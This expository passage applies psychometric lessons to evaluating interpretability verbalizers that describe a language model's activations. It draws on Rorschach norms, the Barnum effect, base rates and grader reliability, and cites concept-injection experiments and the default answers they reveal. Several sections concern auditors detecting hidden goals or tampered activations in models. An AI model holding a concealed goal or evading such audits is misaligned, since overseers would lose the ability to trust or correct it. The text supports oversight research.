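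Some answers are uninformative because they are true of nearly everyone. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality questionnaire and, a week later, a character sketch supposedly based on their answers. Every student got the same sketch, with most of its statements taken from an astrology book. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average, a result psychologists call the Barnum effect. The students may have been right that the sketch described them, since most people do sometimes doubt their decisions and want to be liked, but they were wrong to conclude that the questionnaire had revealed this. If Forer had written a different sketch for each student and asked them to find their own in a shuffled pile, statements that fitted everyone would not have helped them.

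### A dispute over norms

Psychologists judge whether an answer is unusual by comparing it with norms, which are records of how a reference group answered. Lilienfeld and colleagues avoided calling most projective techniques "tests", partly because these techniques lack well-calibrated norms. The Comprehensive System had norms, but psychologists began to argue around 2000 about whether those norms were right.

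*Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System* (Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2001) cites a study of 123 adults who were not psychiatric patients. About one sixth scored in the pathological range on the Comprehensive System's Schizophrenia Index. In addition, 29% gave at least one Reflection response, in which a person sees something and its mirror image, although the system treated this as a rare sign of narcissism.

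Inaccurate norms can make a study misleading. A 1994 book compared the Rorschach answers of prisoners with antisocial personality disorder to the published norms, and concluded that the prisoners were narcissistic, anxious and disordered in their thinking. Wood and colleagues point out that ordinary American adults depart from the norms in the same ways. The book had no comparison group of its own, so it could not show that the prisoners differed from other people.

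Meyer (2001), in *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms*, defended the system. He argued that Exner's reference group was healthier than average by design, because nobody in it had a history of psychiatric treatment and Exner had recruited 94% of them through their jobs or through social and interest groups. The critics had relied on a review of 32 samples, at least five of which included current or former patients. Meyer found that only about half of the answers Exner's 1974 tables listed as good fits to the shape of the blot still counted as good fits in the 1995 tables. Exner had collected his reference group before 1985, so people tested later faced a stricter standard. Meyer also pooled results from 2,125 people in nine countries who took the test outside clinics. Averaged over 69 scores, they looked 0.38 standard deviations less healthy than Exner's reference group,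 a difference equivalent to about 6 IQ points. Meyer concluded that the norms do not make people look too ill.

Meyer's explanations for the gap are plausible, but they don't remove it. By his own figures, these volunteers differed from Exner's sample of outpatients starting therapy by only 0.03 standard deviations. A clinician who compared a healthy person with the old norms would still have seen signs of illness, whether the cause was a healthy reference group or a change in the scoring. An average over 69 scores can also hide larger errors in a few of them, and the largest gaps were in the scores for how well answers fit the blot. Wood and Nezworski (2001) report in *Problems With the Norms of the Comprehensive System for the Rorschach* that three of the published commentaries agreed that the norms had serious problems, while Exner and Meyer disagreed. By 2007 Meyer had co-authored the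 advice in Shaffer and colleagues to stop using the old workbook norms.

New norms did not fully solve the problem. In the 2007 collection, the share of answers that fit the blot in a conventional way was .68 in Exner's new American sample, .49 in another American sample of similar age, and between .41 and .59 in all the other adult samples. Differences in recruitment or in how examiners gave the test may explain this. For activation descriptions, it is safest to collect the comparison data in the same experiment, with the same prompt, layer, injection strength and grader. If the grader's instructions change, the evaluator should regrade the controls too.

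### How much an answer is worth

The likelihood ratio states how strongly an answer favours one hypothesis over another:

LR = P(answer | state present) / P(answer | state absent)

An answer with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against the state. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the state is present by ten, but the resulting probability also depends on how common the state is. In the example of the couplet about the carrot, the state is that the target model plans to end the next line with "rabbit". The figures below are invented.

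| Part of the description | Frequency with the plan | Frequency without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text sets up a continuation | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |
| The continuation involves a rabbit | 30% | 0.5% | 60 |

When the plan is present, the verbalizer makes the first statement far more often than it mentions the rabbit. But the first statement is almost no evidence of the plan, because the verbalizer makes it nearly as often when there is no plan. A mention of the rabbit is strong evidence because it rarely appears without the plan, even though the verbalizer misses the rabbit 70% of the time.

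That ratio of 60 depends on which texts count as "without it". A rabbit might appear in only 0.5% of descriptions of texts in general. But among texts in which somebody grabs a carrot and the model has no plan to mention a rabbit, the figure might be 25%, because carrots suggest rabbits, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. The psychologists who argued over Exner's reference group faced the same choice of comparison. The right comparison is with cases that resemble the real one in everything except the state.

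Information theory gives a way to score a verbalizer over many trials. The mutual information between the state S and the answer A is

I(S; A) = Σ P(s, a) · log [P(a | s) / P(a)]

where the sum runs over every combination of a state s and an answer a. If the verbalizer always gives the same answer, then P(a | s) and P(a) are both 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the answer carries no information about the state. It can still be right very often. A verbalizer that always answers "yes" will be 90% accurate on a test where "yes" is correct 90% of the time.

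A verbalizer can give varied answers that don't depend on the activation. If it picks at random from a hundred stock descriptions, with the same probabilities whatever vector it receives, then P(a | s) = P(a) for every answer, and the mutual information between its answers and the activation is zero. An evaluator who reads twenty different, lively descriptions may still find it hard to believe that none of them depends on the activation.

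### Four kinds of control trial

Control trials estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio. This table lists four useful kinds, each of which keeps more of the real procedure than the one above it.

| Control | What the experimenter does | What can produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Puts the question to the original, untrained model as ordinary text | The wording of the question |
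| No injection | Gives the verbalizer its full prompt but adds no vector | The wording and the verbalizer's training |
| Random vector | Injects a random direction with the same length as the real vector | Also, any disturbance of that size |
| Another input's activation | Injects an activation from a different text, at the same layer and a similar position | Also, whatever real activations have in common |

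Comparing neighbouring rows helps locate the source of a default answer. If the verbalizer mentions a secret without any injection and the untrained model doesn't, the verbalizer's training is probably responsible. If it mentions a secret only after an injection, and random vectors produce that answer as readily as real ones, then the disturbance alone is enough to cause it.

If the method adds the vector to an existing activation, the experimenter can run a control without the vector by skipping the addition. If the method replaces the placeholder, there is no obvious equivalent. The experimenter can leave the placeholder alone, but the model may then describe the placeholder, or they can inject a vector of zeros. A random vector used as a control has to match the length of the real one, because injection strength may affect the answers. The Activation Oracles' injection formula handles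 this by rescaling every vector.

Another input's activation is usually the strictest of the four controls. A random direction is unlike the activations the verbalizer was trained on, so the verbalizer may produce nonsense or a denial. A random-direction control would then underestimate how often a real but irrelevant activation would produce the answer. Using other inputs' activations also takes little extra work, because the evaluator can grade each description against the states of all the other inputs. With 100 inputs, this gives 9,900 mismatched pairs. These pairs show how often a description fits a state it was not generated from, though they are not independent, since each description appears in 99 of them. For the couplet, the most useful mismatches would be other rhymes about animals and vegetables.

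None of the four shows whether the verbalizer could have inferred its answer from the input text. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a model the text without the activation. That comparison is part of the question of what a description adds.

### "Apple" as a default answer

Lederman and Mahowald found the clearest example of a default answer when they repeated Lindsey's concept-injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama, using 821 concepts and a range of layers and strengths. In 4,733 trials, Qwen reported detecting an injected thought but named the wrong concept. It named "apple" in 3,542 of these (74.8%). Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. "Dog" came second for Qwen and third for Llama.

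"Apple" was not among the 821 concepts, so that answer could never be exactly right. If it had been on the list, Qwen would probably have seemed very good at recognizing it.

The prompt alone does not explain the models' habit of answering "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald ran the prompt from the main experiment without injecting anything, Qwen's probability for "apple" never rose above 0.014% at any layer. The models also don't consistently produce "apple" when asked for a word. Without injection, Qwen gave it a probability of 97% for "Name a word" but only 2.4% for "Pick a random word", and Llama gave it 0.01% even for "Name a word", preferring "Cloud". Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause of the habit open. They did not inject random vectors, which would have shown whether any sufficiently strong disturbance makes Qwen say "apple".

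A control without injection would not have revealed this default. In trials without injection, both models always denied detecting a thought, so they never had to guess what it was. The default also varied with the layer and strength of the injection. At some early layers and moderate strengths, "apple" made up more than 85% of Qwen's wrong guesses, so controls from one layer may not show what the default is at another.

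The number of control trials also matters. Lederman and Mahowald report no false alarms in 30 trials without injection on Qwen and none in 50 on Llama. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama. This hardly matters at the best layers, where Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%. At the worst layers, the rates were 3.6% and 4.3%, and there were too few controls to rule out false alarms as the explanation.

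Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. They averaged 4.06 on a five-point scale of concreteness, against 3.70 for the injected concepts, and 6.59 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, against 5.79. Llama's wrong guesses were also more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts, and they were more common words. An evaluator should therefore estimate how likely each answer is by default instead of only excluding the most frequent one. For example, "milk" and "secrecy" were both injected concepts, but a correct guess of "milk" is probably weaker evidence than a correct guess of "secrecy".

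Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models do not know what was injected, since their wrong guesses bear no relation to it. The scoring weakens this argument. They instructed their grader, another language model, to accept any guess in the same "semantic neighborhood" as the concept and to mark a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated, so wrong guesses were unrelated by definition. But the scoring cannot explain why three quarters of the wrong guesses were the same word, and the argument also rests on other experiments with the timing and duration of the injection.

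### Default answers from training

Training can give a verbalizer a default of its own. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found a way to look at one directly. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which transforms a vector before the model receives it in place of a word:

f(h) = α · h + b

h is the vector to describe, α is a single number that scales it, and b is a bias vector that the adapter adds every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has 4,097 trainable numbers, 4,096 of them in b. The training data paired vectors with short labels. Some of the vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, and others represented the topics of Wikipedia articles.

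The bias vector b is the same for every input, so it cannot carry any information about a particular vector. Yet it accounted for about 85% of the total improvement on the sparse autoencoder's features. The loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted the correct labels) was 4.83 with no adapter, 4.54 with scaling alone, 1.79 after adding the bias vector, and 1.62 with the best of the more complex adapters.

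To find out what the bias b contains, Pepper and colleagues put all the labels for one set of features in capital letters and trained a new adapter on them. Every description came out in capitals when they scaled the input vector down so that b dominated, but only 1.4% did when they scaled it up. The descriptions were most accurate at scales in between. They conclude on their project page that the bias "mostly carries format/style" while the activation supplies the meaning.

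Another of their tests shows why the word "mostly" matters. If h is a vector of zeros, the adapter's output is just b, and whatever the model writes is its default. One adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". The same kind of adapter on a different model described a British psychedelic rock band, and on a third the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. Adapters trained on sparse autoencoder features gave blander defaults, such as a remark that the assistant is providing a list of options. When the researchers sampled more varied answers for the zero vector, the first adapter repeatedly produced descriptions related to Russian culture, including Turgenev, Soviet filmmakers and émigré authors. An auditor who saw any one of these descriptions alone would have had no reason to suspect that the vector was all zeros.

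A verbalizer with a strong default can still be useful. Lower loss partly reflects how predictable the labels' phrasing is, so 85% of the gain in loss need not mean the same share of the gain in accuracy. A larger adapter, trained on the Wikipedia topics, described topics it had not seen in training. For 82.9% of these, its description matched the correct topic more closely than any other in a set of about 50,000, which would be impossible if it gave the same description every time.

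### Vague answers and invented details

Activation Oracles, the question-answering verbalizers described earlier, have a problem much like the Barnum effect. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) tested publicly released versions for the Qwen3 models on tasks unlike those the oracles were trained on. The answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the answers gave details that were confidently worded but made up.

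Suppose a model is partway through a geometry problem and the verbalizer writes that it is considering how to proceed. A grader would probably mark that correct, but would also mark it correct if the model were planning a holiday. The numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio are therefore both close to 1. Asking for more detail at least makes errors visible. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target model an arithmetic problem and asked the verbalizer to predict the answer before the model had written any of it. The verbalizer produced the same handful of numbers regardless of the problem. Any one of those numbers might have looked like a reading of the model's calculation, and only the repetition across problems showed that it was a default.

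A verbalizer can also give a detailed and accurate answer without using the activation. Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models tend to censor, and found that the verbalizer's answers came mainly from what it had learned in its own original training. They recommend that future evaluations always include a run without the activation. On tasks closer to their training, the verbalizers did get information from the activation. For example, they could detect that someone had subtly steered the target model before the effect showed in its text. The researchers think the limitations can probably be fixed.

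Forer's shuffled sketches suggest a fairer way to score vague answers. The evaluator can show a grader the description along with the correct state and several others from the same experiment, and ask which state it describes, rather than whether it fits a single state. If the description fits all of them, the grader will choose correctly only as often as by guessing. The alternatives need to be similar to the correct state, because if that state is a geometry problem and the rest are recipes, even a very vague description will pass.

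### Chance hits when many outputs count

The scoring rule can raise the rate of chance hits even if each individual answer is rarely right by default. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the evaluator gets one description from each, and a trial succeeds if any of them matches the state. If each has a 5% chance of matching by accident and they are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³² = 1 − 0.19 = 0.81

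A verbalizer that gets no information from the activation would succeed 81% of the time. Keeping that rate to 5% would require each description to have at most a 0.16% chance of matching by accident.

Descriptions from neighbouring layers tend to resemble one another, which lowers this chance. It would be 34% if the 32 layers formed eight groups and every layer in a group gave the same description, and 5% if all 32 layers gave the same description. The evaluator cannot calculate the chance from the number of layers alone and has to measure it with controls.

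Pepper and colleagues used a rule of this kind in a test of hidden reasoning steps. A model that completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" may represent Plato internally, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions him. The researchers generated ten descriptions at each of 32 layers and about 20 token positions, or roughly 6,400 per prompt, and counted a success if any of them named the hidden step. The method succeeded on 56.4% of 500 prompts without an adapter and on 91% with one.

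With 6,400 independent attempts, an accidental match in only about one of every 7,700 descriptions would produce a success rate of 56.4%. A verbalizer that tends to mention famous people could plausibly match that often by chance. The match rates on prompts where both methods succeeded are more convincing. There, 0.38% of the descriptions named the missing link without the adapter and 4.26% with it, both well above one in 7,700. But these averages are inflated because they include only prompts that had already produced a match. Grading the descriptions for each of the 500 prompts against the missing link from a different prompt would show how many successes the rule produces by chance.

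A related problem is that picking the best of several descriptions can inflate the reported score. In their tests on sparse autoencoder features, Pepper and colleagues generated six candidate descriptions for each vector and scored them with a partly random procedure. The highest of six noisy scores tends to be too high even if all six descriptions are identical, so they used one round of scoring to choose a description and a fresh round to report its score. They also allowed every competing method six candidates. For the Wikipedia topics, where scoring was not random, they reported the best of the six. Identifying the best description this way requires knowing the right topic, so an auditor with six descriptions of an unknown state could not do it.

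Generous grading produces more chance hits. Under Lederman and Mahowald's grading instructions, a guess of "apple" might count as correct for "lemon", "cherry" or "banana", all of which were among the injected concepts. An evaluator may reasonably accept near misses, because a verbalizer that writes "citrus" for "lemon" has presumably picked up some information about the concept. But the controls must then be graded just as generously. If an evaluator searches descriptions from every layer for a rabbit, a hare or a bunny, the same search has to be run on descriptions of other couplets, and the first search has to find more matches than the second.

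## Allowing for how rare the state is

Suppose a verbalizer's report of a hidden goal has a likelihood ratio of 10. If half of the models under test have a hidden goal, a report raises the probability that a model has one from 50% to 91%. If one model in a thousand has one, the same report raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1%. Auditors mostly look for rare states, so allowing for rarity matters more for them than for laboratory experimenters.

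### Meehl and Rosen's argument

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone. When one patient in ten has a condition, a clinician who never diagnoses it is right 90% of the time, so decisions based on a test must be right more often than that for the test to be useful.

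Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, illustrated the argument with a test that detects 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. In a study with 100 brain-damaged patients and 100 others, it would flag 80 people correctly and 15 wrongly, so 84% of its positive results would be right. But suppose a clinic uses the test on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have brain damage. It would flag 80 of those 100 and 135 of the other 900, so only 37% of its positive results would be right.

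A test can even make decisions worse overall. In another of Meehl's examples, a test detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, again where one patient in ten is psychotic. Per 1,000 patients, the test misses 15 and raises 135 false alarms, for a total of 150 errors, while calling nobody psychotic would produce 100.

Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen noticed their colleagues mistaking the chance of seeing a sign in someone with a diagnosis for the chance of the diagnosis in someone with the sign.

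Suicide is the extreme case, and Rosen (1954) had already used it in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people over eight years without a suicide, and he doubted that its psychologists should spend time counting suicide indicators in Rorschach answers.

Later research makes it possible to estimate what would have happened. *The Rorschach suicide constellation*, by Fowler, Piers and colleagues, tested an index from the Comprehensive System on the records of 104 patients at a psychiatric hospital, 30 of whom had made near-lethal suicide attempts. A cutoff of seven or more indicators gave 79% correct classifications when these 30 were compared with non-suicidal inpatients, and 89% when they were compared with college students. If the index wrongly flagged 21% of people at Meehl's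 clinic, it would have produced about 1,050 false predictions of death by suicide and no correct ones. At 11%, it would have produced about 550 false predictions. These figures are rough, because overall accuracy need not equal accuracy among people who are not suicidal, but no plausible correction would make the index useful for predicting suicide there.

### Positive predictive value

The share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on three quantities:

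- π, the prevalence, is the proportion of cases in which the state is present.
- s, the sensitivity, is the probability of a positive report when the state is present.
- f, the false-positive rate, is the probability of a positive report when the state is absent.

A true positive requires the state to be present and the verbalizer to report it, which happens with probability π · s. A false positive has probability (1 − π) · f. Bayes' theorem divides the true positives by all the positives:

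PPV = π · s / [π · s + (1 − π) · f]

A positive report is more likely right than wrong when π · s > (1 − π) · f, or equivalently when π / (1 − π) > f / s. For the brain-damage test, π / (1 − π) is 0.11 and f / s is 0.19, so a positive result is probably wrong.

When half the trials contain the state, π and 1 − π are equal and cancel, leaving s / (s + f). An experimenter who injects a vector on half the trials can therefore overlook prevalence. This design is a good way to measure s and f, which need not change with prevalence, but it is a mistake to apply its proportion of correct reports to an audit where the state is rare. Lilienfeld and colleagues make the same criticism of studies that compare groups of about equal size with and without a known history, and conclude that a projective index can have construct validity and still be nearly useless for prediction.

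Common states cause the opposite error. If 95% of the texts a target model reads are in English, a verbalizer that always writes "English text" has a PPV of 95% and a likelihood ratio of 1. Meehl, who proposed the name "Barnum effect", similarly complained about psychological reports that described a psychiatric patient as having some trouble relating to others. A high PPV is evidence that the verbalizer has read the activation only if the PPV is well above the state's prevalence.

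### What thirty clean controls can establish

Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen detected injections in 53.9% of coherent answers at the best layer, with no false alarms in 30 controls. Taken at face value, these results give s = 0.539 and f = 0 in the formula, so every positive report would be right however rare injections were.

Thirty controls cannot support that conclusion. If the true false-positive rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent controls is (1 − f)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this probability 5%:

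f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, this gives the 9.5% mentioned earlier. For larger n, the bound is very close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about, or have had, a run of operations without a particular complication.

An auditor might use Qwen's reports to find out whether somebody has tampered with its activations. If the false-positive rate is at the 9.5% bound, a positive report is right 85% of the time when half of the runs contain an injection, but only 5% of the time when one in a hundred does. Even if Qwen noticed every injection, the 5% would rise only to about 10%.

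Llama's bound is tighter, but it also detected fewer injections, so its PPV at the bound is almost the same as Qwen's.

The bound is a pessimistic value, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that choosing upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when they are used in further predictions, and recommends putting all the available information into a prior distribution instead. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows how to do this with the case of one author's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened before her had tested positive. Assuming the test never misses a case, her chance of having the disorder was 100% if the false-positive rate was zero, 4.9% if it was 1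 in 13,000, and 1.7% at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000.

To get a single figure, Smith and colleagues treated their prior knowledge as if it were r′ false positives in n′ earlier tests. After r false positives in n real tests, the expected rate is

f = (r + r′) / (n + n′)

They judged a rate of about 1 in 1,000 reasonable for a test of this kind. Adding 13,000 clean results lowered the rate to 1 in 14,000, which put Casey's chance of having the disorder at 5.3%.

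The same method works for Qwen, but nobody has much experience with tests of this kind. The table shows the PPV under four assumptions about the false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Half of runs injected | One in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% (upper bound) | 85% | 39% | 5% |
| 3.1% (all rates equally likely beforehand) | 95% | 66% | 15% |
| 0.77% (prior worth one false alarm in 100 trials) | 99% | 89% | 41% |
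| 0.06% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The choice of assumption makes little difference when half the runs contain an injection, but the answer depends on it when only one in a hundred does. Thirty control runs are too few to show which row's assumption is correct.

The last row shows that, at a prevalence of one in a hundred, an auditor would need a false-positive rate no higher than 0.06% to be 90% sure of a positive report. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 5,000 controls with no false alarms, or roughly 7,800 with one. Lederman and Mahowald ran 4,105 injection trials at Qwen's best layer, which is plenty for estimating sensitivity. An audit of rare states should put most of that effort into controls.

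Five thousand repeats of one prompt would not be enough, however, because the formula assumes that the controls are independent and that each has the same chance of a false alarm as the audited cases. Lederman and Mahowald's controls appear to have been one prompt run with different random seeds. If Qwen almost never raises a false alarm on that prompt but often does on long legal documents, more repeats of the prompt will not reveal it. The prompt also stated that the experimenters inject thoughts on 50% of trials. A model told that injections are rare might report fewer of them, real or imagined, so an auditor who changes that sentence has to measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate again.

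### When nobody knows the prevalence

Researchers who plant a state know its prevalence because they set it. An auditor usually does not know how many models have a hidden goal or how often a model suspects a test. The overall rate of positive reports, q, offers a way to estimate it. Since q = π · s + (1 − π) · f, it follows that

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose Qwen reported injections in 3% of the runs in an audit. With no false positives, the estimated prevalence would be about 5.6%. With a false-positive rate of 3%, which 30 clean controls do not rule out, the estimate would be zero. So a few positive reports would not prove that the state exists somewhere in the sample. Giving the PPV for several plausible prevalences is then more honest than picking one.

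### Screening, reporting and the cost of errors

A low PPV is acceptable if a positive report only leads to another test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain an injection, and assume the 9.5% false-positive rate. Qwen would flag about 54 of the injected runs and 940 of the others. Only one flag in eighteen would be correct, but the auditor would have about 1,000 runs to investigate instead of 10,000, and those would include more than half of the injections. Casey's result, the screening programme's first false positive, was useful in this way because it led to follow-up tests, which showed that she did not have the disorder.

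Screening with Qwen would also miss 46 injections. A negative report lowers the probability of an injection from 1% to about 0.5%, so it is weak evidence that a run had no injection.

The follow-up test has to be able to come out negative when the first positive result was wrong. Two positive results with independent errors and the same rates as above would raise the probability from 1% to about 25%. Asking the same verbalizer the same question again does not give independent errors, since it will probably repeat a default answer. Checking for a change in the target model's behaviour, or searching its training data, would be a better second test.

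Reporting a positive result as a fact is different. *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice*, by Garb, Wood and colleagues, describes a psychologist, "Dr. B", who lost his licence for a year after a complaint about his drinking. Before returning it, the state board required psychological testing. The examiner found him "entirely normal" on neuropsychological tests and "essentially normal" on the MMPI, but reported severe psychopathology from the Rorschach, and the board refused to return the licence. One Rorschach score, supposed to reflect coping resources, was 4, more than two standard deviations below the average in the published norms. Other researchers had found averages of 4.82 and 4.56 among healthy older adults, and Dr. B was in his sixties. After his lawyer submitted an affidavit on the research, the board settled within days and returned his licence.

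The board had other evidence of a problem, including a recent hospitalization for depression, so the examiner was not screening a healthy population for a rare condition. But the examiner presented a score with a high false-positive rate as a finding about one man, and nobody followed it up until he hired a lawyer. An auditor who reads a single description and reports that a model is hiding a goal would make the same mistake.

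How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the state is present after a positive report, M the cost of missing a real case, and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting on the report is worthwhile when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%, and Qwen's reports would justify a closer look, though only narrowly at the pessimistic bound. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, as it might be when it leads to a public accusation, the threshold is 90%, and the same reports could fall far short of it.

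How readily a verbalizer or its grader should count a description as positive also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Meehl imagined improving an index of schizophrenia so that it detects 20 percentage points more of the real cases but raises the false-positive rate by 5 points. At a clinic where one outpatient in ten has schizophrenia, that means 20 more correct diagnoses and 45 more false alarms per 1,000 patients. The new index is better only if a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator who starts accepting "citrus" for "lemon" also trades more false alarms for fewer misses, and can calculate the size of that trade from the controls. If a verbalizer attached a probability to each answer, and those probabilities matched how often the answers were right, the evaluator could accept only answers above a threshold set by how bad each error is.

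## Checking that repeats, describers and graders agree

Sensitivity and false-positive rates depend on someone deciding whether each description matches the state. If two graders would decide differently, the rates depend on who did the grading. A verbalizer may also describe the same state differently when asked again, and a second verbalizer trained on the same target model may disagree with the first. Psychologists call consistency across graders, repeats and describers "reliability".

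### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders each mark 90% of descriptions as matches, and they agree on 84% of the descriptions. That sounds good, but two people handing out marks at random in those proportions would both say "match" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "no match" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

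Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. For these graders it is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11.

Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal, in *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, found the same problem in the manual for Exner's scoring system. The manual mostly reported percentage agreement. About 5% of Rorschach answers describe an inanimate object in motion, such as a swaying tree. If two scorers each gave this code to 5% of answers independently and at random, they would agree on 90.5% of answers. The manual reported 93% agreement in one study and 95% in another. If the scorers used the code for 5% of answers, those figures correspond to kappas of only about 0.26 and 0.47.

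Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common matches are. Two graders who each judge 90% of true matches and 90% of true mismatches correctly, with independent errors, will agree on 82% of descriptions regardless of how many are true matches. But their kappa will be 0.64 if half of the descriptions are true matches and 0.39 if 90% are. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the graders roughly equal numbers of real descriptions and mismatched ones from control trials, without saying which are which.

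### The intraclass correlation

Kappa suits yes-or-no judgements. For scores on a scale, such as a rating of accuracy from 0 to 1, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things scored and how much from disagreement between scorers. Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues (2002), in *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System*, used the one-way form:

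ICC = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (k − 1) · MSW]

MSB measures how much the scored records differ from one another, MSW measures how much scorers differ on the same record, and k is the number of scorers per record. By a common convention, values above .74 are excellent, .60 to .74 good, .40 to .59 fair, and below .40 poor.

In one sample, five clinicians scored each of 19 patients' records. For a score based on shading, the mean square between patients (MSB) was 1.44 and the mean square within patients (MSW) was 0.39, giving an ICC of .35. For a score based on black, white and grey, MSB was 10.40 and MSW was 0.31, giving an ICC of .87. The clinicians disagreed by similar amounts on both scores. The shading score had a low ICC mainly because these 19 patients hardly differed on it, and in a pool of 219 records its ICC was .90. Likewise, an evaluator who tests graders only on descriptions of very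 similar texts may get a low ICC even if the graders are competent.

### The ceiling that reliability sets on validity

Random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else. In classical test theory this puts a limit on validity:

r(xy) ≤ √[r(xx) · r(yy)]

r(xy) is the correlation between a test and a criterion, and r(xx) and r(yy) are their reliabilities. If the ratings of descriptions have a reliability of .50 and the criterion has one of .80, the correlation between them cannot exceed √.40, or .63. When an experimenter planted the state and knows it exactly, r(yy) is 1 and only the reliability of the ratings matters. Lilienfeld and colleagues misprint the rule in their review, where they write that validity is limited by the square root of "validity" instead of reliability.

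The formula assumes that errors in the test and the criterion are unrelated. If the same model grades the description and also labels the target's internal state, its biases affect both measurements and can push the correlation above the ceiling the formula gives.

### How well Rorschach scorers agree

For years, textbooks repeated Exner's claim that every score in his system had a reliability of at least .85. Lilienfeld and colleagues answered with a study by Acklin and colleagues (2000), in which two trained graduate students scored a clinical and a non-clinical sample of 20 records each. The median ICC was in the low .80s, but the lowest was about .20 and roughly half fell below .85. The Schizophrenia Index reached only .45 and .56 in the two samples. Acklin and colleagues considered anything above .60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues thought that threshold might be adequate for comparing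 groups in research, but they doubted that psychologists should assess individuals using scores with reliabilities below .80. They noted that every subtest of a leading intelligence test reaches at least .90.

Meyer and colleagues replied with much larger samples.

| Who scored the records | Records | Median ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 66 | .85 |
| Experienced researchers | 65 | .96 |
| Clinicians who had attended training workshops | 19 | .97 |
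| Clinicians in daily practice, then researchers | 69 | .95 |
| The four samples combined | 219 | .93 |

In the combined sample, the Schizophrenia Index reached .87. Meyer and colleagues argue that small samples tend to give low and unstable estimates, and by their figures an ICC of .50 from 20 records has a 95% interval from .09 to .77. That may explain part of the gap, although the index was low in both of Acklin's samples. The scorers' experience probably matters too, since the median for Meyer's students was close to the median for Acklin's. The two sides also applied different standards, so a reliability of .78 is excellent by the convention Meyer and colleagues used but below the .80 that Lilienfeld and colleagues wanted for assessing individuals.

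Wood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that scoring reliability in ordinary practice was unknown. The only relevant evidence they had found earlier was a quiz that Exner gave to more than 300 people who had attended his workshops. Their error rates ranged from about 15% for one class of codes to 27% for another. The fourth sample in the table tests reliability in ordinary practice directly, and it was good. But the sample comes from one psychiatric hospital, where the two researchers who rescored the records also worked, so the scorers may have shared local habits.

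Total scores can also be highly reliable when many single answers are scored wrong. Meyer and colleagues took 57 records, randomly replaced 30% of the answers' scores with wrong ones, and still got a median ICC of .82 between the original and altered totals. Random errors partly cancel when a scorer adds up many answers, but errors that all go in one direction, as when a scorer misunderstands a rule, do not.

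Even if Meyer and colleagues are right, the Rorschach's validity remains modest. According to the panel under Rosenthal, its average correlation with outside criteria was .29. With a median scorer reliability of .93 and a criterion reliability of .70, that correlation could be at most about .81. The ceiling would be somewhat lower because people answer differently from one day to the next, but disagreement between scorers cannot be the main reason the correlations are low.

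### Agreement between graders

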